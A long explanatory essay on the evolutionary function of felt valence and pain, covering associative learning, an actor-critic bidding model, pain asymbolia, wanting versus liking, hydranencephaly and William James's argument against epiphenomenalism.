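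The thesis suggests a test, because some animals have evolved simpler lives. A young sea squirt swims freely, but it soon attaches itself permanently to a rock and breaks down most of its brain. If Veit is right, animals that settle into such a life should lose any signs of valence they had. Finding elaborate trade-offs in an animal with a very simple life, or none in an animal with a complicated one, would count against the thesis.

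### Learning about new combinations

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect feeling with learning. A sea slug can learn that a light touch comes before a shock, but not much else. An animal with what they call unlimited associative learning can learn the value of an entirely new combination of sights, sounds and smells, or of a new series of actions, and then build on what it has learned. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, so no set of reflexes could include a response to every one.

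According to Fitch and colleagues' summary, this learning combines several senses, short-term and long-term memory, valence and the animal's own actions. All vertebrates can do it, as can some arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses. Ginsburg and Jablonka think it appeared in the Cambrian and evolved more than once. They treat it as a marker of consciousness, meaning that an animal capable of it is conscious. An animal incapable of it could still be conscious, so finding feeling in one would not refute them.

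Some evidence from people links difficult learning to awareness. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone before blowing a puff of air at their eye. When the tone continued until the puff, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed that the puff followed it. When a short silence separated the two, only people who had noticed this pattern learned to blink at the tone.

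These volunteers were aware that the tone predicted the puff, but the experiment didn't measure how unpleasant the puff felt or whether the unpleasantness helped them learn. It is therefore evidence about consciousness in general more than about felt valence. The insect researcher Lars Chittka and colleagues, whose view Fitch and colleagues also summarize, doubt that the function of consciousness lies in associative learning, although they accept that felt emotions can improve learning. The clearest evidence against Ginsburg and Jablonka would be a person learning new combinations of this kind from things they had never consciously perceived.

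### Pain as a price

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), begin by objecting to most accounts of this kind. They argue that it is not enough to assume that an animal that feels and cares about outcomes will have a stronger motive to act. A reward function can tie motivation directly to outcomes, as it does in learning machines, and feelings would then have no obvious function.

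Their own proposal uses an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. An actor selects actions, and a critic estimates how well things are going and corrects the actor. Kolodny and colleagues suppose that a brain has several actors, such as one for feeding and one for escape, which bid for control of the body. On their account, pain reflects a penalty that the system imposes on actors for bidding. The penalty keeps the bids reliable, so that the system can learn from them. Biologists explain some signals between animals in a similar way. For example, a peacock's large tail is a reliable sign of health because a weak male couldn't sustain one.

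A simple case shows how a cost can produce honest bids. Suppose that two actors each bid between 0 and 10, and that every extra unit adds five percentage points to an actor's chance of taking control. If control is worth *v* to an actor and it bids *b*, the bid is worth *vb*/20 to it. When bids are free, both actors do best by bidding 10 every time, so the bids carry no information. Now suppose that a bid costs *b*²/40:

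net gain from bidding = *vb*/20 − *b*²/40

This is largest when *b* equals *v*, so each actor does best by bidding exactly what control is worth to it.

| Worth of control | Cost of bidding | Gain from bidding 3 | Gain from bidding 8 | Gain from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 8 | none | 1.20 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 3 | *b*²/40 | 0.23 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| 8 | *b*²/40 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

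Such a penalty would serve no purpose in a reflex, because a reflex doesn't compete for control. The proposal also implies that pain should depend partly on what else the animal has reason to do. Hungry mice show less lasting pain than well-fed ones, which roughly fits this prediction but also fits the simpler idea that hunger takes priority. If pain depended on the injury alone, that would count against the proposal.

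Kolodny and colleagues give pain a more specific job than the other accounts do, but their opening objection still applies to it. In the table, subtracting a number was enough to make the bids honest. To answer the objection, they would need to show that a brain can't charge its actors without making the animal suffer, and the mathematics of bidding doesn't show that.

### The motivational regress

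In 1751 David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and when asked why he wants that, he says that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason. Hume concluded that a chain of reasons has to end in something a person wants for its own sake.

*The motivational regress*, a LessWrong post, uses this idea to argue that evolution had to make humans conscious. These are the main steps of the argument.

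1. Humans have a powerful, flexible ability to plan, which the post calls the Planner. It compares the likely results of different actions.
2. It can't choose between results unless some count as better than others. A bare report such as "water reserves = 3%" doesn't make any result better.
3. If each goal matters only as a means to another, the Planner never reaches a reason to act. It needs something that it values for its own sake.
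4. Evolution couldn't supply this by giving the brain the single goal of spreading its genes, because the brain has no running measure of fitness.
5. What evolution could do was turn signals from the body into pushes and pulls that the Planner can't reason away.
6. These signals could not motivate the whole animal unless it felt them.

The fourth step is sound. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why human motives are so varied, points out that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Before then, no brain could have worked out which actions would spread its genes, so having that goal would have been useless.

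The third step also seems right, but a built-in objective would meet its requirement. A chess program looks ahead and plays the move that leads to the highest score. It doesn't need a reason to prefer high scores, because it is built to choose them. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows, then demands another premise, and so on forever. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is something a reasoner does, and that no extra premise can take its place. Likewise, a planner has to be built to act on some values, and no extra reason can substitute for that.

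People, unlike chess programs, can question their goals. But anyone who can ask "Why should I care about staying alive?" can also ask "Why should I care that this hurts?" If the answer is that pain simply moves people, then a built-in objective could simply move them too, and it would end the series of questions as well as a feeling does.

*The motivational regress* gives two replies to this objection. The first is that evolution builds on existing reflexes and drives, and couldn't have installed one overall objective from above. This rules out a goal of maximizing fitness, but not an objective that selection put together from many proxies, such as Keramati and Gutkin's measure of drive.

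The second reply is that separate objectives will conflict, and settling the conflict will take a higher objective, which restarts the regress. But a procedure is enough to settle a conflict, such as Keramati and Gutkin's formula or the calculation of expected free energy in Solms and colleagues' agent. After introducing the compelling signals, the post says that it has described only a function and has not yet shown that consciousness is necessary. In its last step, it assumes that a signal the animal doesn't feel couldn't motivate it, which is the point in dispute.

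Moncoucy and colleagues give a different reason for thinking feelings are special. They say the values in a simple learning machine matter only for the responses they trigger, whereas people and other sentient animals care about their experiences for their own sake. People run ultramarathons and go bungee jumping for the thrill, even when this does nothing for their fitness or lowers it. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that feelings began as signals of what was good for the body and then became goals themselves.

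This is a plausible history of human pleasures, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that feeling is responsible. Any agent that pursues a proxy will keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. If the prediction by Solms and colleagues is correct, their agent will keep returning to a place that does it no good, whether or not it feels anything.

Moncoucy and colleagues accept that unfelt processes could in principle do everything they attribute to feeling, but reply that such processes would have needed a different evolutionary history. This claim is more modest than the regress argument and easier to defend. Animals had to evolve to pursue something for its own sake, and that may have been feeling, even if something else would have worked.

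## Whether drives can work without feeling

Someone who burns a hand normally senses the heat, finds it unpleasant and pulls away, all within about a second. Injuries, drugs and some experiments can separate the sensation, the unpleasantness and the urge to act. These cases are the best available evidence about what feeling adds to a drive.

### Pulling away before the pain

Castellote and Valls-Solé timed how soon people feel a painful heat pulse in *Temporal relationship between perceptual and physiological events triggered by nociceptive heat stimuli* (2019). A plate on the skin of 15 volunteers warmed from 32°C to 52°C in 286 milliseconds. The volunteers watched a fast clock and reported where its hand had been when they felt the heat. On average, they reported feeling the heat 342 milliseconds after the heating began. When they had to react with one of their own hands as quickly as possible,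 they took 464 milliseconds.

The withdrawal reflex is faster than a deliberate reaction. Researchers usually trigger it with a brief electric shock and record the muscle response, most often in the leg. By convention, they attribute muscle activity to pain only from about 90 milliseconds after the shock, and attribute anything earlier to touch. But *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* found many earlier responses that were just as painful, possibly because some nociceptors in human skin conduct as fast as touch fibres, as Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024) note in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*.

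The reflex probably precedes the pain by only some tens of milliseconds. The difference between 90 and 342 milliseconds is about a quarter of a second, but it includes the time the plate took to heat up. A shock activates nerves immediately, while the plate took about 186 milliseconds to reach 45°C, which is roughly where heat starts to hurt. Counting from that point, the volunteers felt the heat after about 156 milliseconds.

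Evidence from spinal injuries is better because it doesn't depend on timing. Many people with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a foot away from a pinprick they can't feel. Withdrawal can therefore work without felt pain. But a reflex is much simpler than a drive, so this is weak evidence that thirst could too.

### Pain that doesn't bother people

Pain asymbolia, in which people say they feel pain but don't mind it, usually follows a stroke or brain tumour in adulthood. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total since then at about 30. The most careful study is still one from 1988, in which Marcelo Berthier and colleagues examined six patients. All six had damage to the insula, an area of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain, and to the parietal operculum, which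 partly covers it.

In *Pains that Don't Hurt*, Bain (2014) describes how these and earlier patients behaved. None of Berthier's six patients pulled away from painful stimuli or grimaced, and some smiled or laughed. They weren't angry with the examiners. Their hearts sped up and they sweated, as other people's bodies do in response to such stimuli, so the danger signals were reaching at least part of the nervous system.

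Berthier's team gave three of the patients an electric current and asked them when it first hurt and when it became unbearable. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that the patients first felt pain at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between the current that first hurt and the current that became unbearable was over 600% larger in the patients. They could therefore tell fairly well when a stimulus became painful, but they tolerated far more of it.

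The patients also ignored dangers that weren't causing them pain. Most didn't react when an examiner came at them with a hammer or a needle, or warned them that something was about to hurt. One recognized the horn of an approaching lorry but didn't respond, and the lorry almost ran him over. Others put their fingers into flames. They seemed even worse at learning to avoid injury than people born unable to feel pain.

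The philosopher Nikola Grahek, who brought asymbolia to other philosophers' attention in 2007, thought these patients feel pain without its painfulness. This fits an older hypothesis by the neurologist Norman Geschwind that the damage disconnects the cortex that registers the stimulus from the areas that produce an emotional response. Bain objects that a loss of painfulness explains why a patient smiles at a pinprick, but not why the patient ignores a warning. Even people born unable to feel pain try to avoid injury when they know it is coming.

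In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain both kinds of indifference. Klein thinks of pain as a command to protect part of the body. An asymbolic patient is then like someone who hears a police officer shout "stop" but doesn't realize who the officer is shouting at. Bain agrees that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but reads Klein as saying that their pain is still unpleasant, which wouldn't explain why they don't wince or why they say the pain doesn't bother them. Bain thinks that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to one's body as bad, and that people who stop caring about their bodies no longer represent damage this way, so their pain stops being unpleasant.

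Philip Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, attributed this indifference to low activity in the front of the insula, which helps give signals from the body their emotional significance. On this account, the brain predicts distress, and when none comes, the pain seems to be happening to somebody else. But the damage in asymbolia is mainly towards the back of the insula. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, therefore proposes that this area normally helps the brain treat danger signals as belonging to a bodily self. When it fails, the signals don't seem to concern the patient, and no distress follows. The later account fits the injuries better, but it mainly concerns signals from inside the body, not external warnings such as a lorry's horn.

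All of these accounts assume that the patients feel pain, but Griffith and Kind think the case reports don't establish this. Two patients in a 1931 study said they remembered the examiner inflicting pain but hadn't felt it. Many patients also had trouble with language. Schilder and Stengel's first patient said a pinprick hurt, but only after they asked her whether it did, and she added that perhaps it was her heart that hurt.

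Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no language problems and that nearly all of them acknowledged pain in at least one test. The insula is close to the brain's language areas, so a large injury will often damage both. Duval and Klein also point to a much more common experience that resembles asymbolia. Patients who have just had morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

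The role of the insula is also uncertain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that no study had replicated the 1988 finding and describes a patient with extensive insula damage on both sides who still reacted emotionally to pain.

Surgeons once used lobotomy as a last resort for chronic pain, and its effects differed from those of asymbolia. According to Gerrans's 2024 summary, patients said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, while their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or even exaggerated. Bain thinks the operation may have removed their anxiety about the pain rather than its unpleasantness, since they still winced at new pains.

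If asymbolic patients do feel pain, their indifference shows that the sensation alone is not enough to make a person avoid harm. It doesn't show that unpleasantness normally causes the avoidance, because the same injury could have removed both the unpleasantness and the avoidance. Asymbolia also isn't an example of a drive working without feeling, since the drive to avoid harm is missing too. Someone whose drive changed while their feelings stayed the same would be an example.

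### Faces too brief to see

Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger looked for such a change in thirsty people in 2005. Their volunteers judged whether each face in a series was male or female. Just before each one, a happy, neutral or angry face flashed up for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the volunteers to notice. The volunteers then poured themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, happy faces also raised how much thirsty volunteers would pay for the drink. The faces had much less effect on people who weren't thirsty, and none of the volunteers reported any change in their feelings.

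In 2018 Winkielman and a colleague again found that briefly shown happy and angry faces had opposite effects on how much people drank. Pictures of pleasant and unpleasant objects had the same effects as the faces, but words tended to have the reverse effect. The study supports the original result, although a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence.

The result is usually taken as evidence of unconscious emotion, but the volunteers' feelings may have changed too slightly for a rating scale to detect. Mikhalevich describes a broader dispute about such evidence. People often fail to recognize their own mood, and some philosophers point out that they may still feel it.

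The volunteers presumably felt thirsty throughout. The faces changed how strongly that thirst affected their drinking, perhaps without the volunteers feeling the change. If so, unfelt processing influenced a drive, but this does not show that a person would go looking for water without feeling thirsty.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge is better known for separating two parts of reward that people usually experience together. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or its cue has on an animal, and "liking" is the animal's reaction when it gets the reward, such as the lip-licking in the salt experiment.

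Berridge and Terry Robinson showed in the 1990s that wanting can disappear while liking remains. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in a part of rats' brains important for motivation. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar just as much as before. Wanting can also increase without any increase in liking. Mice with a genetic change that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons work harder for sweet food but don't show more signs of liking it. Some people with addictions similarly describe a growing craving for a drug they enjoy less and less.

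This is strong evidence against the idea that animals pursue rewards only because the rewards feel good. Mikhalevich quotes a nearly identical idea as the starting assumption of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and colleagues. But an animal that wants something without liking it may still feel the wanting, as people with cravings do.

Signs of liking may also occur without feeling. Rats whose brainstem has been disconnected from the forebrain still lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Babies born with little more than a brainstem make similar faces. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brainstem can produce pleasure and disgust by itself or whether these expressions can occur without feeling.

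### LeDoux's survival circuits

Joseph LeDoux did much of the research on rats that made the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre, but he has since argued that this name is a mistake. In his view, the amygdala belongs to a "survival circuit" that detects threats and organizes the body's defences. Other survival circuits deal with needs such as food and water. He regards conscious fear as a separate state, which arises when systems in the cortex represent the danger and the body's response to it.

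LeDoux has several kinds of evidence for this separation. People shown threatening pictures too briefly to notice them can sweat and show activity in the amygdala, yet report no fear. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues found that three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, so the amygdala can't be necessary for every kind of fear. Drugs that make rodents less timid have been rather disappointing as treatments for anxious people. LeDoux thinks this is because the drugs change defensive behaviour more than the feeling of anxiety.

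People report fear when surgeons electrically stimulate the amygdala. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) quotes LeDoux's explanation that the stimulation activates other networks, which send signals to working memory, and the person identifies the signals as fear. This explanation does not place the feeling in the amygdala.

Solms and Panksepp think this greatly overstates the cortex's role. Electrical stimulation deep in an animal's brain can set off complete patterns of emotional behaviour, such as attack or flight. Animals will also act to repeat some of these states and escape others, even when the stimulation is in the periaqueductal grey, a region in the upper brainstem. Solms and Panksepp take this behaviour as evidence that the states feel good or bad.

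They also distinguish between having a feeling and knowing that one has it. An animal could be happy or sad without being able to recognize it. If so, the cortical systems in LeDoux's theory may let people notice and describe their fear rather than cause it. People's reports can't easily settle this, because a person has to notice a feeling to report it.

### Life without a cortex

Animals that lose their cortex still behave emotionally, although they should lose their feelings if feelings depend on the cortex. Solms and Panksepp report that these animals are more emotional than normal ones and still find deep brain stimulation rewarding. Panksepp once showed students pairs of rats, one normal and one that had lost its cortex soon after birth. Most students picked the rat without a cortex as the normal one, probably because it was livelier.

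Striking human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, in whom a stroke or other damage before birth has destroyed nearly all the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent time with several of these children and their families, and published his observations in 2007. The children smile and laugh when they are pleased, and arch their backs and cry when they aren't. When an adult they know plays with them, they can go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some learn to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise, or to press a switch that turns on a favourite toy.

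Some of these children have islands of cortex left. Solms and Panksepp argue that this tissue can't explain the behaviour, because autopsies show scarring and no working connections with the thalamus. Children who still have visual cortex, for instance, are blind.

Solms and Panksepp also describe a patient of Antonio Damasio's who had lost the insula on both sides to a brain infection. Asked what he would say if his mind were really somebody else's, he asked when the transplant had been. The case is good evidence against the neuroscientist Bud Craig's proposal that the insula is the basis of the feeling self, but it is not evidence against LeDoux's view, because most of the patient's cortex was intact.

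LeDoux can accept everything that Merker saw and still doubt that the children feel. Survival circuits could produce their smiling, crying and learning to press a switch. Even learning from punishment doesn't require a brain. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats, so that their hind legs had no connection with the brain, and gave one leg a shock whenever it hung down. The rats soon held that leg up most of the time, but rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. Few people would conclude that the lower half of a spinal cord suffers, so learning to escape from something doesn't by itself prove that it feels bad to the animal.

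The children's behaviour can't prove that they feel nothing, either. They can't speak, but speech depends on the cortex, so they couldn't report feelings even if they had them.

We usually infer that other people are in pain from their behavior and from the similarity of their brains to ours. Children with hydranencephaly behave in many of the same ways as we do, but their brains differ from ours in the very part in dispute. Their brains may also have developed unusually to make up for the loss, as the brains of young mice seem to do when researchers destroy their hunger neurons. Even if these children feel, it wouldn't follow that an adult's feelings arise in the brainstem.

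The children's behaviour is still much richer than that of an isolated spinal cord. It changes with the person they are with and builds up during a game, so they more likely than not feel something. Newen and Montemayor accept this for the basic alarm feelings in their ALARM theory, but reject Merker's more radical view that consciousness never depends on the cortex. Their position is plausible, but it also depends on the uncertain inference from behaviour to feeling.

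### Whether valence and consciousness are one trait

If valence can be unfelt, as LeDoux's survival circuits suggest, then explaining why valence evolved would not automatically explain why consciousness did. Mikhalevich sets out what someone would have to show to get from the first explanation to the second.

1. Valence plausibly helps animals choose and learn. Suppose that selection favoured it for this reason, which makes it an adaptation.
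2. This makes consciousness an adaptation too only if consciousness and valence are parts of the same trait. If they aren't, consciousness looks like a by-product of selection for valence.
3. Biologists disagree about how to divide an animal into traits. Mikhalevich assumes, for the sake of argument, that features belong to one trait if selection favoured them for the same function. Bones and feathers are both parts of a wing because both help a bird fly.
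4. If valence is a quality of experience, it is always conscious. But this isn't enough to make them one trait, just as blueness wouldn't be part of the wing even if every feather were blue. The feeling has to contribute to what valence does.
5. If valence is instead a representation that need not be felt, the answer depends on how it and consciousness are connected. If valence merely causes consciousness, consciousness is a by-product. If both contribute to the same function, such as making difficult decisions, and selection favoured both for it, they are one trait.

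The argument shows that many theories of why feelings evolved explain why valence is useful, then attribute the benefit to consciousness without establishing that consciousness contributes to it. It doesn't show that consciousness is a by-product. Consciousness could also have started as a by-product and become useful later, much as feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly.

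The fourth step is harder to apply to feelings than to feathers. A researcher can dye a feather and see whether the bird still flies, but nobody knows how to remove the feeling from a valence while leaving everything else unchanged. If valence is a quality of experience, removing the feeling also removes the valence. The test must then compare felt valence with some unfelt substitute, and the result depends on how good a substitute one imagines.

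Experiments on people could still provide evidence. Mikhalevich mentions Johannes Mahr and Bob Fischer's suggestion that feeling a valence may let an animal learn things about value that it could not learn from an unfelt representation. Researchers could test this by seeing whether people can use rewards they don't consciously feel to learn the value of something new and weigh it against other goods. If they did this as well as people who felt the rewards, it would count against the suggestion. If they did worse, the experimenters would have to rule out that the unfelt signals were just weaker. Winkielman's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it showed that faces changed how much people drank over a few minutes but didn't test whether anyone had learned anything.

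Comparing species could also help show whether drives need feeling. Some sea slugs have a circuit that gives what they sense a valence, marking it as rewarding or aversive, and uses this to guide their movements and learning. If valence is always conscious, these slugs feel. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce feeling, while Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that evaluation becomes feeling only in animals that can freely learn which of their own actions bring rewards. If biologists could tell which animals are conscious, they could check whether feeling appears wherever valence does, or only in animals that face certain kinds of problem.

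But they would need a reliable sign of consciousness first, and Mikhalevich points out that this is circular. Knowing what consciousness does would help biologists work out which animals have it, but they need to know which animals have it to discover what it does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth expects researchers to escape the circle gradually, as physicists did with temperature, when better thermometers and better theories helped improve each other.

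Selection tends to remove features that use energy or tissue but do nothing, as it has removed the eyes of many cave fish. If being conscious of a need took energy or brain tissue beyond what it takes to represent the need and act on it, consciousness probably wouldn't have lasted unless it was useful. Proof that consciousness uses these extra resources would therefore be a different kind of evidence that it is useful, but Mikhalevich says that nobody yet has independent evidence that it uses them.

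## James's argument that feelings must have effects

William James argued that feelings have effects, on the evidence that harmful conditions mostly feel bad and beneficial ones mostly feel good. He thought he could show that feelings have effects from this pattern, without an experiment that removed the feelings.

James was arguing against the "automaton theory", now called epiphenomenalism, which Thomas Huxley had defended in a lecture in Belfast in 1874. The theory appealed to physiologists who hoped to explain voluntary action as mechanically as a reflex. Alexander Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, traces James's reply back to an essay James wrote in 1879. James complained that the theory makes consciousness a passenger on a ship, free to stay on board but not to touch the helm. The passage that philosophers still discuss is in *The Principles of Psychology*.

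### The argument in steps

William Robinson (2014), in *James’s Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. For the most part, what benefits us feels pleasant and what harms us feels unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
4. The hypothesis that they have effects is therefore better than the hypothesis that they have none.

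James wanted to know why the things that animals avoid also feel bad. Even an epiphenomenalist can use natural selection to explain why animals mostly avoid what harms them, but that doesn't explain why those things feel bad.

To support the third step, James imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the pleasure were "efficacious enough to make him immerse his head in water", the animal would live for four or five minutes. Over many generations, selection would leave only animals that found suffocation unpleasant. But if pleasure had no effects, an animal could love suffocating, come up for air anyway and raise as many young as its neighbours. James then saw no reason why burning could not be thrilling and breathing agony. The only other explanation he mentioned for the match between feeling and benefit was a harmony that existed from the start, which he expected the scientific supporters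 of the automaton theory to reject.

This is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to pick the illness that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Other evidence can outweigh it. Physicalism and interactionism both allow feelings to have effects, so Robinson thinks it reasonable to extend the conclusion to say each is a better hypothesis than epiphenomenalism. But each has its own problems. Interactionists, for example, have to explain how something nonphysical moves a body whose movements already seem to have sufficient physical causes.

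Robinson also points out that James wrote about "consciousness" when his argument concerns only pleasure and pain. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the unpleasantness of a burn has effects but leaves open whether the experience of seeing a blue sky does.

### Popper's version and the by-product reply

The philosopher Karl Popper published a simpler evolutionary argument in 1978. Mørch reconstructs it in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* as follows: experience evolved; if epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless; useless features don't evolve; so epiphenomenalism is false.

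The argument's weak point is the claim that useless features don't evolve. C. D. Broad anticipated the problem in 1925, and Frank Jackson made it well known in 1982 with the example of a polar bear's coat. The coat's weight is a burden, but it evolved because a thick, warm coat is bound to be heavy. Experience could likewise have evolved as a useless by-product of useful brain processes. Epiphenomenalism does imply that selection never favoured experience for its effects, since experience has none, but Popper was wrong to infer that experience could not have evolved at all.

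The by-product reply explains how useless feelings could exist, but not why they match the animal's needs so well, which was James's question. Gaudry (2018), in *Liking What's Good for You*, compares epiphenomenal feelings to male nipples, which evolved without affecting fitness, but argues that real feelings are too appropriate to have evolved that way. Hunger comes before eating and eating relieves it, and fatigue comes before rest.

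An epiphenomenalist can make the reply more specific by supposing that pain is a by-product of the brain process that makes animals avoid injury. Pain would then reliably accompany injury without having any effects. Similarly, if Huxley's steam-whistle were on the pipe that works the brakes, it would sound whenever the train slowed down, but it wouldn't slow the train.

This explains the timing, but not why the process that makes animals avoid injury should produce pain rather than pleasure. An engineer can explain the sound of a locomotive's whistle by tracing the pipes, but an epiphenomenalist can only say that a psychophysical law connects this brain process with this feeling.

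### The inborn pattern of pleasures and pains

Klein thinks epiphenomenalists have underestimated James, who knew about by-products and used them to explain other mental traits. For instance, James thought the paralysing fear of heights was probably a by-product, because it varies enormously from person to person and does a climbing species more harm than good. He expected traits favoured by selection to be nearly universal and well designed.

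The pleasures and pains tied to survival do much better on both counts. Klein restricts the argument to these feelings, and to the inherited pattern in them. This excludes a taste for music or drink, which varies too much between people. On this reading, the argument has to explain the whole inborn arrangement, in which many kinds of feeling line up with many states of the body in almost everyone.

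Biologists treat complexity as a sign of selection. They believed that the pecten, an elaborate structure full of blood vessels in the eyes of birds, was an adaptation before they had a good idea what it was for. Klein argues that pain is complex too, using a catalogue of pains that the writer Grant Allen published in 1877, from chapped lips and torn nails to gallstones and amputations. These pains have a stable order of severity. Almost anyone, in any culture, would say that breaking a limb is worse than pulling out a hair.

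Precision is another sign of natural selection. When an insect lands on an Australian triggerplant, a column swings up and dabs it with pollen, which works only if the column and petals have the right size, weight and shape. Klein finds precision in feelings too, since greater harm tends to hurt more and different conditions have their own feelings, such as thirst during dehydration and a craving for salt when sodium runs low. Klein argues that it would go against the standards of evolutionary biology to assert without argument that all this arose without selection.

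The pattern is real, though it has exceptions. A kidney stone can be agonising although it rarely kills, and many early cancers don't hurt. Even so, the pattern makes the crude reply that feelings are just by-products look weak.

It is less of a problem for the more specific reply. A triggerplant's shadow is as intricate as its outline, although selection never acted on the shadow. Selection has shaped the brain's danger signals so that a broken leg produces a stronger signal than a pulled hair. If a single psychophysical law makes pain increase with signal strength, the pains will have the same order as the signals.

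Complexity and precision alone also can't explain why harm feels bad rather than good, if creatures that enjoyed harm could survive. Such creatures would feel more pleasure the worse an injury was, so that a pulled hair was mildly enjoyable and a broken leg was bliss. Their feelings would form just as complex and precise a pattern as ours do.

### Creatures that enjoy injury and flee from it

Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* describes creatures of this kind, called pain-pleasure inverts. They behave exactly as we do but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and pain where we feel pleasure. Being stabbed with a knife gives an invert great pleasure, which makes it scream and run away. Eating causes it terrible pain, which makes it go on eating.

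Natural selection would keep inverts, because they would escape from fires, eat when they were short of food and have as many children as we do. They still sound absurd, and nobody thinks they exist.

James overlooked inverts because he assumed that a pleasure with effects would make an animal seek whatever caused it. On that assumption, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water. But the same pleasure would drive an invert to the surface, so the invert would live as long as any other animal. The third step of the argument must therefore assume that feelings have the right effects, not just that they have effects.

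The table shows what selection would do under two possible sets of laws. In both, feelings cause behaviour, and animals vary in which feeling an injury gives them.

| What feelings do | What an injury feels like | What the animal does | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain repels, pleasure attracts | Painful | Flees | Survives |
| Pain repels, pleasure attracts | Pleasant | Stays | Dies out |
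| Pain attracts, pleasure repels | Painful | Stays | Dies out |
| Pain attracts, pleasure repels | Pleasant | Flees | Survives |

Selection removes animals that enjoy injury under the first set of laws, as James said, and animals that suffer from it under the second. Because the laws determine which animals are removed, selection cannot determine which set holds. It can explain why harm feels bad only if bad feelings already go with avoidance.

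The match between harm and unpleasantness therefore has two parts. The first is that harm goes with avoidance, which selection explains. The second is that avoidance goes with unpleasantness. This second fit is called psychophysical harmony, and the evolutionary explanation assumes it. *Psychophysical Harmony*, a paper that uses the fit to argue for a creator, makes the same point and adds that biologists do nothing wrong by assuming the link, since explaining psychophysical laws isn't their job. Saad (2022) similarly says in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* that selection can explain how feelings came to occur in the situations they do, given what each feeling does, but can't explain why each feeling has the effects it has.

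### Why physicalism and interactionism face the same problem

James's argument was supposed to favour the views on which feelings have effects. In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, Corabi (2014) claims to refute all arguments of this type. Robinson disagrees with Corabi about much else but agrees on the main difficulty, which is that physicalism and interactionism can't explain the link between unpleasantness and avoidance any better than epiphenomenalism can.

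The problem is easiest to see with interactionism, because the psychophysical laws that give feelings their effects could have been different. If the laws had made pain attract and pleasure repel, evolution would have produced inverts, animals that feel pain at what helps them survive and pleasure at what harms them. An interactionist can posit a law that pain makes animals flee, but an epiphenomenalist can just as easily posit a law that whatever makes animals flee also produces pain.

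The problem is harder to see under physicalism, which holds that feelings are brain states, so no laws are needed to connect the two. On this view, the unpleasantness of a burn is a state of the brain, much as water is H₂O. But physicalism alone doesn't settle which state it is, so researchers would have to discover that. As far as anyone could tell beforehand, the brain state that makes an animal pull away might have turned out to be pleasure, with every neuron firing exactly as it does now.

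A physicalist may answer that this was never a real possibility. If unpleasantness is a certain brain state, it could not have been any other, just as water could not have been anything but H₂O. According to Mørch, Corabi's response is that evidence supports an explanation only if the explanation gave us more reason to expect that evidence. Mørch compares the physicalist's answer to the theory that everything that happens had to happen. On that theory, every lottery result was inevitable, but nobody could use it to predict a single number, so lottery results don't support it. Dualists could also say that their psychophysical laws had to be as they are, but this wouldn't give their view any more support either.

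Another answer is that identities don't need explaining. Once someone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why. Robinson argued in 2007 that the identity between a feeling and a brain state is different, because it still seems to need an explanation after we accept it. Many physicalists agree that they should at least explain why it seems that way. Only analytic functionalism, which makes avoidance part of what "pain" means, rules out inverts from the start.

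### Working out the odds

Evidence supports one view over another if it is more likely under the first view than under the second. Suppose that, as far as we know in advance, pain could go with avoidance, pursuit or neither, and so could pleasure. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible arrangements. If all nine are equally likely, the actual one, pain with avoidance and pleasure with pursuit, has a probability of 1/9.

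In their general forms, none of the three views implies a particular arrangement. According to interactionism, feelings have effects of some kind. According to physicalism, they are physical states of some kind, and according to epiphenomenalism, they are by-products of such states. The actual arrangement therefore has a chance of 1/9 under each view.

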